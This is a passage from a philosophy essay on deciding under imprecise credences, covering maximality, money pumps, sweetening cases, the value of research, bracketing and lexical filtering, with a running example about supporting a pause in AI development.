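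A person who chooses an undominated plan will also never come to prefer abandoning it, provided that every function gives some positive probability to each fact they might learn. Suppose that after learning some fact E they would rank another course of action above the rest of the plan on every function. Then a plan that included switching if E turned out to be true would have had a higher EV on every function, by the probability of E times the gain, so the original plan would have been dominated. The reverse isn't true, because a series of undominated acts can add up to a dominated plan, as the two bets show.

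Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops the idea into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are still open and acceptable by its present preferences. It discards any plan that was strictly dominated by another at an earlier point, and it may pick any of the rest. Suppose the agent has refused bet A and has no preference between taking and refusing bet B. Refusing B would complete the plan of taking neither bet, which was dominated at the outset by the plan of taking both, so the rule requires taking B.

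Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never carry out a plan that another available plan dominated, provided their preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The theorems assume that beliefs are precise and that the incompleteness has another source, so they don't directly cover a person with a representor. For that person, the simpler argument about switching after E supports most of the same conclusion.

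Elga anticipated the appeal to plans and objects to it with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, Sally has refused A and is now offered B. In another, she is offered only B. Taking B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it, so it seems she can't be rationally required to take B in one and free to refuse it in the other. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. The same objection applies to the proposal that a sequence of acts can be irrational even when each act in it is rational.

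A third proposal is that refusing A narrows the person's credence in H to between 0.6 and 0.8, which makes B attractive. This seems hopeless, because by the same reasoning putting on a poncho would make people more confident of rain.

The objection to plans is weaker. Sally has no preference between taking B and refusing it in either situation, so keeping to a plan never requires her to act against a preference. It only settles a choice that her credences leave open. Bradley and Steele likewise argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

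Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. According to Elga, he thought that making every choice fit the same probability function would make our judgements too rigid over time. It is hard to believe that refusing both bets is rational when someone has announced them in advance, but easier when the second offer comes as a surprise, since a donor who turns down one project without knowing about the next hasn't ignored a sure gain. Choices about AI policy are mostly of this second kind, which limits how much a rule for plans can forbid in practice.

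John Wentworth raised a different worry in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which was that an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will behave from then on as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that several plans were permissible at the start, and that the agent might choose another if it faced the same decision again. A campaigner could act for years like someone with a precise credence of 0.6 that a pause helps, even though the rule would also have permitted her to spend those years opposing one.

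### Money pumps

A money-pump argument is meant to show that people with a certain pattern of preferences can end up paying to keep what they already had, even if they foresee every choice (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*). The classic target is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson also uses such arguments against incomplete preferences.

Suppose an organisation is running the improved campaign for a pause, which also trains safety researchers. Maximality permits it to close the campaign and do nothing, because neither option dominates the other. Later, maximality permits it to start an ordinary campaign without the training, for the same reason. The organisation then has a campaign that is 0.05 worse on every function than the one it gave up. Precise credences rule out this sequence, because anyone who thinks doing nothing is at least as good as the improved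 campaign must also think doing nothing is better than the ordinary one.

However, nothing forces the organisation to make either change. Petersen distinguishes money pumps that force a loss from those that merely permit one, and this pump merely permits it. To show that the organisation's preferences are irrational, the argument needs an extra assumption, which *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies as decision-tree separability. Under this assumption, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, not on those turned down earlier. Without it, the organisation can remember the improved campaign and decline to start a worse one. *There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because the arguments need substantive assumptions that may be false.

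Elga's objection about Sally relies on the same assumption. DiGiovanni finds that assumption far less plausible than his own premise about what justifies an impartial preference. It has some appeal for consequentialists, who usually ignore sunk costs because those costs don't affect which of the remaining options is better. But when neither remaining option is better, a person can base the choice on the past without giving up anything they prefer.

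Even if the arguments succeed, they would show only that people must rank supporting a pause against doing nothing, but not which way to rank them. Elga allows that several precise credence functions may be reasonable on the same evidence, so one person could adopt a credence of 0.6 and support the pause while another adopted 0.47 and opposed it.

### The sweetened boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who has no preference between two items, A and B, and would still have none if a dollar were added to either. A fair coin determines which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B. Someone else then adds a dollar to the left box. Hare asks whether the person should choose that box.

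The left box offers equal chances of an improved A and an improved B, while the right box offers equal chances of the plain versions, which seems a clear reason to choose the left. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between an improved A and a plain B, and if it landed tails, the choice is between an improved B and a plain A. The person has no preference in either case, so they know that they wouldn't prefer the left box if they could see into both. If it is always permissible to defer to a better-informed version of oneself with the same preferences over outcomes, then it is permissible to take the right box and leave the dollar.

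Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for taking the dollar. Maximality agrees if the items are options with imprecise EVs. Let A be supporting a pause and B be doing nothing, and let the sweetener be worth 0.05:

EV(left) = 0.5 × (2q − 1 + 0.05) + 0.5 × 0.05 = q − 0.45

EV(right) = 0.5 × (2q − 1) + 0.5 × 0 = q − 0.5

The left box is better by 0.05 on every function, so maximality requires choosing it. The person will lose that preference once they open the boxes, whatever is inside. Clifton objected to the same feature in a case where a coin flip decides between two bets.

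Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, divide the sweetener between two people. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly better artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. A fair coin determines the outcome of each lottery:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person artist, second banker | First person banker, second artist |
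| Lottery 2 | Both better-off artists | Both bankers |

Every possible outcome of Lottery 2 is incomparable with every possible outcome of Lottery 1, so Lottery 2 isn't better according to Negative Dominance, the principle that also counted against mixtures. But both lotteries give each person an even chance of either career, and only Lottery 2 offers the improved artist's life. Lottery 2 is therefore better for both people and so, it seems, better overall. Tarsney and colleagues present this contradiction as an argument that the two lives are comparable.

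They also think that people who want to keep incomparability would do best to give up Negative Dominance. This suits anyone who thinks of incomparability as disagreement between several acceptable complete rankings, as Mogensen does when he compares maximality to supervaluationism. If a ranking puts the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, two better-off artists beat any outcome of Lottery 1. If it puts the banker's life higher, two bankers do. On every ranking, some outcome of Lottery 2 beats some outcome of Lottery 1, though not always the same one. But a person who reasons this way can no longer claim that it is always permissible to defer to a better-informed self.

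DiGiovanni groups both cases as arguments from deference, although the premises of *Share the Sugar* concern dominance and the good of individuals. He replies that we can't learn from such principles which of two actions has the better expected consequences, or why. Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge a similar worry, that it would be strange if principles about lotteries determined whether an artist's life is better than a banker's. DiGiovanni's reply doesn't show that violating the principles is acceptable. But a follower of maximality who takes the dollar doesn't violate the most compelling of them, so Hare's case gives that person little reason to adopt a precise credence about the pause.

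### Advising a friend after learning more

Judging plans matters more when the person expects to learn something. Suppose a friend plans to give $1,000 to AI alignment research next week, but will give $2,000 if you praise the idea and nothing if you advise against it. Before then, you can look into such donations, with a 50% chance of finding a small point in their favour and a 50% chance of finding a small point against them.

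Let v be the value of a $1,000 donation under a given credence function, and suppose v ranges from −10 to 10 across the representor. A favourable point raises v by 0.1 and an unfavourable one lowers it by 0.1.

| Plan | Expected donation | EV |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $1,000 | v |
| Praise the idea whatever you find | $2,000 | 2v |
| Advise against it whatever you find | $0 | 0 |
| Follow the evidence | $1,000 | v + 0.1 |

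The last figure is 0.5 × 2(v + 0.1) + 0.5 × 0. Following the evidence leaves the expected donation at $1,000 but moves the money to the case where it does slightly more good. This plan dominates saying nothing, so maximality forbids saying nothing and permits the other three plans.

After finding a favourable point, you still can't tell whether the donation does good, because its value could be anything from −9.9 to 10.1. A person who considered the advice only at that stage would be free to keep quiet. The plan does not allow this, even though the evidence never shows whether the donation's value is positive or negative.

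This result depends on the odds. If p is the probability of finding a favourable point, the advantage of following the evidence over saying nothing is

(2p − 1)v + 0.1

When p is 0.49 and v is 10, the plan's advantage is −0.1. If v ranges from −10 to 10, the advantage is positive on every credence function only if p stays between 0.495 and 0.505. If p is known but isn't 0.5, the person could compensate by adjusting the size of the donations, but no exact adjustment is possible when p is imprecise. The plan also loses its advantage when nobody can tell whether a new consideration counts for or against donating, which is common when weighing effects over a million years.

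DiGiovanni adds that the example compares two people who have both done the research. It doesn't show that doing the research is better than spending the week on something else, because research has side effects. Extra donations have side effects too, so the new point must strengthen the overall case for the friend giving more, not just the case for alignment research.

One could try to extend the argument to a whole life, such as that of someone who changes course on learning how farmers slaughter shrimp but never responds to evidence about the long-run future. It's doubtful that any reasonable probability function makes this the best way to respond to everything they might learn. DiGiovanni answers that a plan can be permissible without being best on any reasonable function, because the representor may have gaps. If a person's credence could be between 0.2 and 0.49 or between 0.51 and 0.7,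 they may still bet as if it were 0.5. Similarly, they may act as if an intervention's long-run effects were close to zero, even if every reasonable function gives it large effects, good or bad. This defence works for maximality but not for E-admissibility, which forbids any plan that is best on no function in the representor, even if the representor has gaps.

### When research is required

The usual argument for investigating first is that information has value if it could change what we do. The pause example shows how much this can settle. Suppose a study has probability r of pointing the right way, whether a pause would in fact lower the risk or raise it. The person plans to support the pause if the study is favourable and to oppose it otherwise. This plan gains 1 with probability r and loses 1 with probability 1 − r, so its EV is

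r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1

The credence q has dropped out, so the uncertainty about whether a pause helps doesn't make the value of the study imprecise. If the study costs 0.05, the results are as follows:

| Reliability of the study | EV of the plan | What maximality permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | −0.01 | All three original options, but not the study, which doing nothing dominates |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Supporting at once, or the study |
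| 0.70 | 0.35 | Only the study |

In the last row, the plan beats even the highest EV of supporting the pause immediately, which is 0.3. Maximality and E-admissibility then both require the study, although the sign of the pause's EV is unresolved. A free study would have this effect only if its reliability were above 0.65. Above that level, either result settles the sign.

Waiting differs from doing nothing because the person who waits plans to act on what they learn. Someone with no such plan gets 0 on every probability function, whatever the study finds. Waiting can also mean losing the opportunity to influence a pause. If there's a 50% chance of that, the plan in the last row is worth 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.15. It still dominates doing nothing, but supporting the pause at once becomes permissible again.

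The calculation treats the study's reliability, r, as known. If r could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75, the plan is worth between −0.15 and 0.45, and maximality permits the study and all three original options. For an impartial altruist, r is the probability that the study correctly identifies the effect of a pause on the whole future, and nobody has been able to check how well any method does this. Someone concerned with the next ten years can estimate r more easily, because researchers can test how well their methods predict whether companies comply with a rule or how fast chips accumulate.

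### Saving and building capacity

A person could build up resources that would be useful in many futures instead of commissioning a particular study. Magnus Vinding makes a case for such flexible resources. Money, skills and a network of capable people can support a campaign for or against a pause, so it seems less important to know today which is right.

DiGiovanni objects that gathering these resources also has large effects of unclear sign. A growing community concerned about AI draws talent and public attention to the field, and some of the people it attracts may speed up AI development. Even promoting wisdom and cooperation, which sounds safer, might encourage commitment races, in which rival groups hurry to bind themselves to threats or demands before the others do. One reader of his argument found it hard to believe that such risks outweigh the obvious benefits. But gathering resources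 dominates doing nothing only if the benefits outweigh the risks on every function, and the reader's doubt may not be enough to show that.

Vinding's index can favour an action that maximality leaves unranked. Suppose building capacity has an EV between −0.1 and 0.5. Maximality doesn't rank it against doing nothing, but the index favours it to degree 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The index can't support the argument if the ends of the range are too vague to compare, as DiGiovanni expects them to be for effects on the whole future.

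The objection applies more strongly to some resources than to others. A savings account affects the world much less in the meantime than a new movement does, so it keeps the option to act open with fewer unknown effects. But savings help only if whoever controls them later knows more and still has good aims. A donor who expects to learn a lot in the next two years can rely on this more than one who leaves money to successors a century from now.

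### Simulated agents in "The Learning Trap"

*The Learning Trap* (2026) uses simulations to argue that clueless people should explore. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. Dan Pandori chose the line of argument, reproduced the results and submitted the essay to the competition that Thornley won.

In the first of its three models, an agent chooses 500 times among ten interventions and a safe option worth 0. The true value of each intervention comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half do harm. Each time the agent tries one, it gets a noisy observation of that value. The model compares four agents:

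- a precise Bayesian, who starts with a single probability function and updates it;
- a "defaulter" with imprecise credences, who tries an intervention only if its EV is above 0 on every function;
- a "free-picker" with the same imprecise credences, who chooses at random among the undominated options;
- an agent who picks interventions at random throughout.

Over 300 runs, the Bayesian earned about 661 on average and the free-picker about 670, a difference the essay attributes to chance. The random agent earned roughly nothing. The best of ten such interventions has an average value of about 1.54, so an agent who knew from the start which one was best would have earned about 770. The defaulter never acted, because its range of EVs for every intervention initially included negative values, and without trying any it never got the evidence that would have narrowed those ranges. The free-picker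 began with eleven undominated options and had fewer than two on average after 100 steps.

*The Learning Trap* concludes that imprecise credences do almost no harm where there is feedback, and that the harm comes from defaulting to inaction. DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction as a default. Maximality doesn't favour inaction either, so the result counts against that default rather than against maximality. An agent that defaults to inaction in this way is also short-sighted, because it judges each trial by its immediate value and never considers a plan to learn from several.

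In the second model, an agent chooses only once, between two actions with equal and opposite values, and gets no feedback. Over 200,000 draws, acting on a best guess earned 0.001 on average, the same as flipping a coin. The simulation's design guaranteed this result by making the guess independent of the truth, though the essay treats it as a concession to DiGiovanni. People who defend best guesses think theirs are slightly better than chance, which the model doesn't test.

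In the third model, the agent discovers considerations by acting. A familiar activity is worth 1 per step. An unfamiliar one is worth 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise causes a one-time harm of 50, after which the agent returns to the familiar activity. Compared with keeping to the familiar activity for T steps, exploring gains T if it goes well and loses about 51 if it goes badly (the harm plus one step's value). Exploring is therefore better when p is above roughly 51/(51 + T). This threshold falls from 0.84 over 10 steps to 0.51 over 50, 0.34 over 100, 0.17 over 250 and 0.09 over 500.

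If p runs from 0.15 to 0.9, exploring dominates staying put over 500 steps, so maximality requires exploring. Over 250 steps it doesn't dominate, because the lowest value of p is below the threshold. Exploring starts to dominate at about 289 steps.

DiGiovanni's first main objection is that the model assumes one visit reveals everything that matters about the unfamiliar activity, while real exploration may uncover some new considerations without uncovering all those that determine whether the activity is good or bad overall. The second is that the time horizon T is uncertain, and if it could be anywhere from 100 to 500 steps, the comparison is unresolved again. Pandori granted that the argument doesn't recommend inaction, but thought the remaining disagreement was an empirical one over how clueless we are about long-run effects and how far evidence can reduce that cluelessness.

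For catastrophic risk, the assumption that an explorer survives a bad result matters even more. Suppose a harmful first contact ends everything, and the agent gets 0 from then on. Exploring is then worth p × 2T and staying put is worth T, so exploring is better only when p is above 0.5, however long the horizon is. Because p ranges from 0.15 to 0.9, no horizon determines which option is better. A longer future makes learning more valuable, but it also increases what an irreversible mistake would destroy. The model therefore supports small trials whose failures people can survive and study, such as testing a reporting rule with a few AI developers, much better than it supports a single irreversible step.

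## Choosing among the options still permitted

In the basic pause example, maximality and E-admissibility permit supporting the pause, opposing it and doing nothing. But these rules depend only on the total expected consequences for everyone, now and in the future. A person may have other reasons that require or forbid one of the three options.

### Norms that don't depend on total consequences

In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni imagines someone deciding whether to kick a puppy. The kick might outrage an onlooker who works in AI safety, and the onlooker might then work harder and prevent human extinction. It's just as easy to imagine the kick making extinction more likely. If nobody can say how these effects balance, maximality permits kicking the puppy. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, because cruelty is wrong whatever its long-term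 effects.

Norms of this kind can also apply to the pause. It would be dishonest to join a misleading campaign, and someone who has promised to speak at a rally is obliged to speak. But most such norms restrict how people act without settling which side they should take. Someone who has made no promises and could campaign honestly for either side gets little guidance from these two norms on whether to support a pause. Compassion doesn't help much either, since each side can point to people it hopes to protect.

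DiGiovanni also thinks falling back on common sense is ad hoc. It gives no guidance when norms conflict, or when much more is at stake under one of them than under the others. Several philosophers have looked for more systematic ways to choose, but each may bring back the arbitrariness that people adopt imprecise credences to avoid.

### Setting aside the future in the donation case

Bracketing means basing a choice on the effects whose balance can be judged and setting the others aside. Kollin and colleagues developed it to explain why a donor should prefer funding bednets to granting wishes even though nobody can judge the long-term effects. Unlike discounting the future, bracketing gives full weight to distant effects whose balance is clear and excludes near ones whose balance is unclear.

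Their donation example has three beneficiaries. The EVs for each are:

| Beneficiary | Bednets | Make-A-Wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Child who would get a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to 5 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to 15 | 6 |

The total for Make-A-Wish lies inside the range for the nets, so maximality permits both donations. Kollin and colleagues set future generations aside because the comparison is unresolved for them. That leaves the two children, for whom the nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so the donor should pay for the nets.

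The example needs a small repair. The nets are worth at most 5 to future generations, and the wish is always worth 5 to them. In Kollin and colleagues' version of maximality, a tie on some functions doesn't block a preference, so the wish is better for future generations and we can't set them aside. The example works if the probability of resources running out could be as low as 0.2 when the donor pays for nets. The nets are then worth between −70 and 20 to future generations, so that comparison is unresolved, as intended, and the choice depends on comparing 10 with 1.

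### Bottom-up and top-down bracketing

Kollin and colleagues define two versions of bracketing. *Bottom-up bracketing* looks at beneficiaries one at a time, drops everyone for whom the comparison is unresolved, and compares the options by their total value for the rest.

*Top-down bracketing* uses the largest groups for which the comparison of total value is settled, meaning settled groups that aren't part of a larger settled group. It ranks A above B if A is at least as good as B for all of these groups and better for at least one.

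In the repaired donation example, the two children form the single largest settled group, so both versions favour the nets. The versions give different results in the next case, which has three people and a proposition E. The credence in E could be anything from 0 to 1. Each row gives one person's welfare under the two options.

| Person | A, if E is true | A, if E is false | B, if E is true | B, if E is false |
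|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The second person does better with A if E is true and with B if E is false, and the reverse holds for the third person. Bottom-up bracketing therefore drops both of them and favours A, which gives the first person 1. But whether or not E is true, A has a total value of 11 and B has 20, so choosing A violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option with a higher total in every possible state is better. Top-down bracketing favours B because B has the higher total for the whole group of three in either state.

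Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. They also consider using bottom-up bracketing only where the overall comparison is unresolved, but this doesn't fix the problem. If we add a fourth person whose stakes leave the overall total unresolved, the amended rule again favours A, even though the second and third people together clearly gain more from B.

The top-down version also has an odd feature. Suppose the first person has a twin with the same stakes, and we pair the first person with the second and the third with the twin. Top-down bracketing favours A for each pair but B for all four people together. Kollin and colleagues accept this because the second and third people provide a strong reason to choose B only when we count them together.

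### A defence of the bottom-up version

In August 2026, a writer using the name Impartial Partially defended bottom-up bracketing in an essay that tied for second place in the competition Thornley won, as Aldred and Tremlett report. The defence starts from the idea that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Given what we believe about E, the first person would object if we chose B. The second and third people would not object to either option, because neither is clearly better for them, so the only objection is to B.

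The essay supports this with an infinite line of people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive. If everyone's welfare rises by 100, everyone is much better off, but there is still exactly one person at each level. A theory based only on the overall pattern of welfare would therefore not count the change as an improvement.

This example shows that it matters how individuals fare, but not that we may ignore people whose own comparisons are unresolved. Mogensen's objection, which Aldred and Tremlett quote, shows the difficulty. If we call whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy", then choosing A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. If we also name the other person, who would get 10 from A and nothing from B, everyone's comparison is settled. Bottom-up bracketing now adds up all three comparisons and favours B by 9, although only the names have changed. Its defender could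 answer that "Twiggy" is a description and not a person, but would then need a theory of which ways of picking people out are legitimate.

### Rankings that run in a circle

Both versions can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, two people have stakes in three options:

| Comparison | Difference for first person | Difference for second person | Favoured option |
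|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | −18 to 8 | A |
| B minus C | 1 | −18 to 10 | B |
| C minus A | −2 | 8 to 10 | C |

In the first two comparisons, only the first person affects the result. In the third, both do, and C is better in total by 6 to 8.

Some philosophers think "better than" can't run in a circle, because of what the phrase means. Kollin and colleagues reply that we can read bracketing as a ranking of what to choose, not of what is better. To choose from all three options, they suggest a rule that forbids an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. No option in this circle has such a rival, so the rule permits all three. Maximality forbids A here, because C has a higher total than A on every function. A person who hoped bracketing would narrow down what maximality permits can therefore end up with as many options as before, or more.

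Cycles also raise the danger of money pumps. Suppose an agent has A and expects three offers in turn: to swap it for a slightly worse version of A, for B, and for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. Reasoning backwards, the agent would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and the worse version of A. Bracketing favours the worse version of A because it is still better than B for the first person. So the agent swaps A for something worse, though they could have kept it.

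Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first removing any plan that a person would have reason to abandon because another plan has better total consequences. C is better in total than both versions of A, so only B and C remain, and bracketing then favours B. The solution sometimes requires choosing against bracketing's pairwise rankings, as it does at the first offer. They also suspect that their version handles information badly and might fail to recommend research that would clarify an unresolved effect, which would be a serious defect in a rule for people who study catastrophic risks.

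### What counts as a beneficiary

The results of bracketing depend on how we divide up the world's value. The most obvious way is by person. A pause in AI development would change when many people meet and have children, so some happy people would exist only if there is a pause, and others only if there isn't. If not existing counts as 0, we can say which option is better for each of these people. Top-down bracketing can then construct one largest group that favours a pause and another that favours no pause, which leaves the choice open. Bottom-up bracketing keeps all of these people, and we probably can't say which option is better for them in total.

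We could count regions of space and time instead. Nobody can say whether a pause makes it more or less likely that a given part of the Earth will contain a happy person in the year 3000, so we leave that region out of the comparison. Clifton thinks that counting regions has a much better chance of guiding action, but that regions don't seem morally relevant in themselves.

DiGiovanni finds it more plausible to count person-moments, or short stretches of a person's life, than whole lives. An example from Toby Crisford shows why this matters. An act gives you a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will almost certainly cut someone in a century, and has larger long-term effects that nobody can judge. If we count whole lives, the long-term effects also prevent us from telling whether the act is better or worse for the injured person, so we leave that person out and choose based on the snack.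 This seems wrong, because we know about the injury and it matters more than a snack. If we count moments, the moment of injury may still count and outweigh the snack. But future moments are as sensitive to our actions as future people are, so this division may also produce conflicting groups.

*Impartial Partially* accepts that bracketing sometimes gives no answer. Suppose an act would certainly benefit Mel by 5, but would also create Alice, with a welfare of −10, with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. The expected total is then anywhere from −5 to 5, and the author thinks that either choice should be permissible. This seems reasonable, but if most real choices are like this one, bracketing will rarely narrow the choice further than maximality does. DiGiovanni expects this to be true of the versions of bracketing with the best moral justification.

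Bracketing may require an arbitrary choice of unit, even though it doesn't require an arbitrary credence. Anyone who chooses regions because they give the intuitive answer about bednets can't use that answer as evidence for bracketing.

### Bednets or a pause

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future, because we can usually judge what is good for at least some people alive now but usually can't judge how our actions affect people in the far future. Defenders of long-term work point to lasting changes, such as extinction, whose value seems clear. Kollin and colleagues reply that even if extinction is clearly bad, it isn't clear which actions make it less likely.

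Suppose a donor could fund a campaign for a pause or buy bednets, and the campaign might raise or lower everyone's risk. Bracketing sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, leaving the child whom the nets would protect. If the units cause no problems, bracketing therefore requires buying nets and forbids both doing nothing and funding the campaign, whereas maximality permits all three. In general, bracketing rules out an action that could be good or bad overall whenever any alternative clearly helps someone.

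When the only alternative is to do nothing, very small effects can decide the choice. Suppose a campaigner can't resolve any effect of campaigning except whether they would enjoy the evening. Bracketing then requires them to campaign if the evening would be pleasant and to stay at home if it would be tedious. This gives a lot of weight to a minor effect when human survival may be at stake.

Bracketing doesn't always count against work on AI risk. One commenter objected that AI might soon kill the people who receive bednets. DiGiovanni answers that a particular intervention would still have to reduce that risk in expectation, and do so more cheaply than other ways of helping. Suppose, for illustration, that the same money could either save one life through bednets or fund a campaign that lowers each living person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by between one in a billion and ten in a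 billion. With 8 billion people alive, the campaign would save between 8 and 80 lives in expectation, so bracketing favours it. But if the campaign might also raise each person's risk by one in a billion, bracketing sets aside its effect on living people and favours the bednets.

Near-term help can also have conflicting effects. In Clifton's example, a campaign to reduce consumption of animal products would spare farmed animals terrible suffering, but it might also leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may be bad on balance. Top-down bracketing could then yield one largest group that counts in favour of the campaign and another that counts against it.

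DiGiovanni also doubts that a verdict from bracketing has the force of an ordinary expected value calculation, since the effects we set aside still matter to us. Impartial Partially replies that the same is true under ordinary uncertainty. If saving a life has an exactly even chance of causing an enormous benefit or an equally enormous harm, we still think we should save it. DiGiovanni agrees that people whose comparisons are unresolved give us no reason to prefer either option. But if we count person-moments, he thinks the verdict is less urgent, because there are long-term reasons on both sides that we can't weigh.

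### Acting on a forced guess

Thornley suggests a simpler method, acting on the credence one would give if forced to name a number. In the pause example, a guess of 0.55 gives supporting the pause an EV of 0.1, so this method selects it.

If the guess is only a way to pick among permitted options, as a coin flip would be, a person who ignores it does nothing wrong. The guess may also be too weak a reason to override other moral views, as Clifton objected. If the person must follow the guess, the method is the same as having a precise credence of 0.55, and a sure loss of 0.11 would be enough to require staying at home.

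It's also unclear how a hunch could justify the choice of number. If the hunch carries information about the effects of a pause, the person should already have used it to narrow the range. Otherwise, it's hard to see why they should choose 0.55 over 0.47. DiGiovanni similarly argues that a mere feeling that an action has better consequences doesn't involve weighing those consequences, so their enormous stakes don't give the feeling more weight.

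Using the same number for every decision has the practical benefit of avoiding dominated plans. Someone offered Elga's two bets who always uses a credence of 0.5 will take both and gain $5 for certain. Someone who always uses 0.7 will take only the second bet, which is also an undominated plan. But any number in the range would provide this benefit if used consistently.

### Ranking values in order of importance

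Kuutti Lappalainen proposed another method, called lexical filtering, in an essay for the EA Forum's discussion week in August 2026. It is for people who put some values strictly above others, so that no gain in a lower value can make up for any loss in a higher one. They choose in steps:

1. Remove every option that is clearly worse than another by the highest value.
2. Among the options left, remove every one that is clearly worse by the second value.
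3. Continue down the list until one option remains or the values run out.

Under the usual method for applying ranked values, a lower value matters only when options are exactly tied on the higher one. Under lexical filtering, it also matters when the comparison on the higher value is unresolved.

Suppose someone ranks impartial welfare first, honesty second and time with family third. In the pause example, impartial welfare rules out none of the three options. If both campaigns involve exaggeration, honesty rules them out and the person must do nothing. If both are honest, the choice may depend on which option leaves an evening free for family. The method can therefore require a particular option in nearly every case, but the requirement may come from a value the person considers far less important than preventing a catastrophe.

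Lappalainen thinks the method is less arbitrary than bracketing because the ranking is a fact about the person's values, not a choice about how to model them. A utilitarian who would never give up any welfare for beauty can still prefer the more beautiful of two worlds with equal welfare. This argument is convincing for exact ties. But when the comparison of welfare is unresolved, the choice may still affect welfare greatly, so letting beauty decide seems stranger. Lappalainen replies that welfare then gives no reason *against* consulting beauty, which is true but leaves the method with little moral weight. Many people also wouldn't accept such a strict ranking of values.

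Jim Buhler raised a related objection. Someone might have a credence of 10% that the effects of our actions fade away after a century, and know what to do if that is true. Buhler asks why this person should consult beauty before acting on the possibility that only near-term effects matter. Lappalainen answers that this possibility is empirical, so the functions in the representor already include it with a weight of 10%, and we can't count it again as a separate value.

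Another problem is that the verdict can depend on options nobody chooses. In an example of Lappalainen's, the representor contains two functions, and these are the EVs by the higher value and the scores by the lower one:

| Option | Higher value, function 1 | Higher value, function 2 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

When all three options are available, C beats B on the higher value, which eliminates B. A then beats C on the lower value, so the method requires A. Without C, the higher value can't separate A from B, and the method requires B because it does better on the lower value. Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, shows that this kind of inconsistency is a general risk for methods that use a second criterion when the first doesn't settle the choice. Lappalainen accepts the inconsistency because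 C, when available, gives the person a reason to reject B.

Lexical filtering can also make information unwelcome. Suppose the higher value puts A ahead of B by 4 on both functions. After a person learns whether some proposition is true, whatever the answer, A will be ahead by 10 on one function and behind by 2 on the other, so the higher value will no longer rank them. If the lower value favours B, the person would choose A now but B after learning. By the higher value, they should give up any amount less than 4 to avoid finding out. Lappalainen suggests judging whole plans in advance to prevent this, but real people may not be able to do so.

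### Bracketing moral theories

DiGiovanni's own proposal applies bracketing to moral views instead of beneficiaries. It is for people who give some weight to several views, where a view consists of a moral theory and principles about what to believe and how to decide. A common way to combine views is to average how strongly each favours an action, weighted by the person's credence in that view. But one view with imprecise values can make the whole average imprecise.

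Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.9 to impartial consequentialism and 0.1 to a view based on honesty, and is considering a misleading campaign for a pause. Compared with doing nothing, the campaign is worth between −0.1 and 0.3 on the first view and −0.5 on the second, assuming we can put both views on one scale. The weighted average ranges from −0.14 to 0.22, so it doesn't determine whether the campaign is better than doing nothing.

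DiGiovanni's method, metanormative bracketing, uses the largest sets of views whose combined verdict is settled. In this example, the only such set contains the honesty view alone, so the person must not join the campaign. If the two views had equal weight, the average would range from −0.3 to −0.1, so the combined verdict would be settled and both views would count.

Lee Elkin proposes letting each view approve the options it permits, which avoids the need for scales. Consequentialism would approve both options and the honesty view only one, so doing nothing would win by 1 to 0.9. But DiGiovanni objects that approval doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Someone who is 51% confident that shrimp barely matter would be free to eat them for a small pleasure, despite a 49% credence that eating them does serious harm. Metanormative bracketing can take the size of the harm into account.

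The method is most convincing when it rules out plainly immoral acts. No plausible view on balance favours kicking a puppy, and several oppose it. Whether the method favours long-term or near-term work depends on how we compare the views' stakes. A view that endorses precise guesses about the far future may imply that astronomically more value depends on long-term work. DiGiovanni doesn't accept that this view should therefore outweigh the others, because its large numbers rest on weak reasons. He compares a 50% credence that a fair coin will land heads with a 50% credence that AI will disempower humanity, which is based on much weaker reasons.

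He tentatively concludes that someone choosing a career is permitted to work on near-term problems. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs strategic advice, he thinks metanormative bracketing would require giving the advice that is best according to long-term views, since giving it is only slightly worse according to the other views. The method can therefore require an action aimed at reducing catastrophic risk even when impartial consequentialism with imprecise credences does not.

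This conclusion depends on the weights, which DiGiovanni treats as precise for simplicity. Suppose one view, with weight w, favours a pause by 1, and another, with weight 1 − w, opposes it by 1. The average is 2w − 1, the same formula as for the credence q in the original example. If the person can say only that w is between 0.45 and 0.65, the verdict is again unresolved. Insisting on a single weight would bring back the false precision the person rejected for q.

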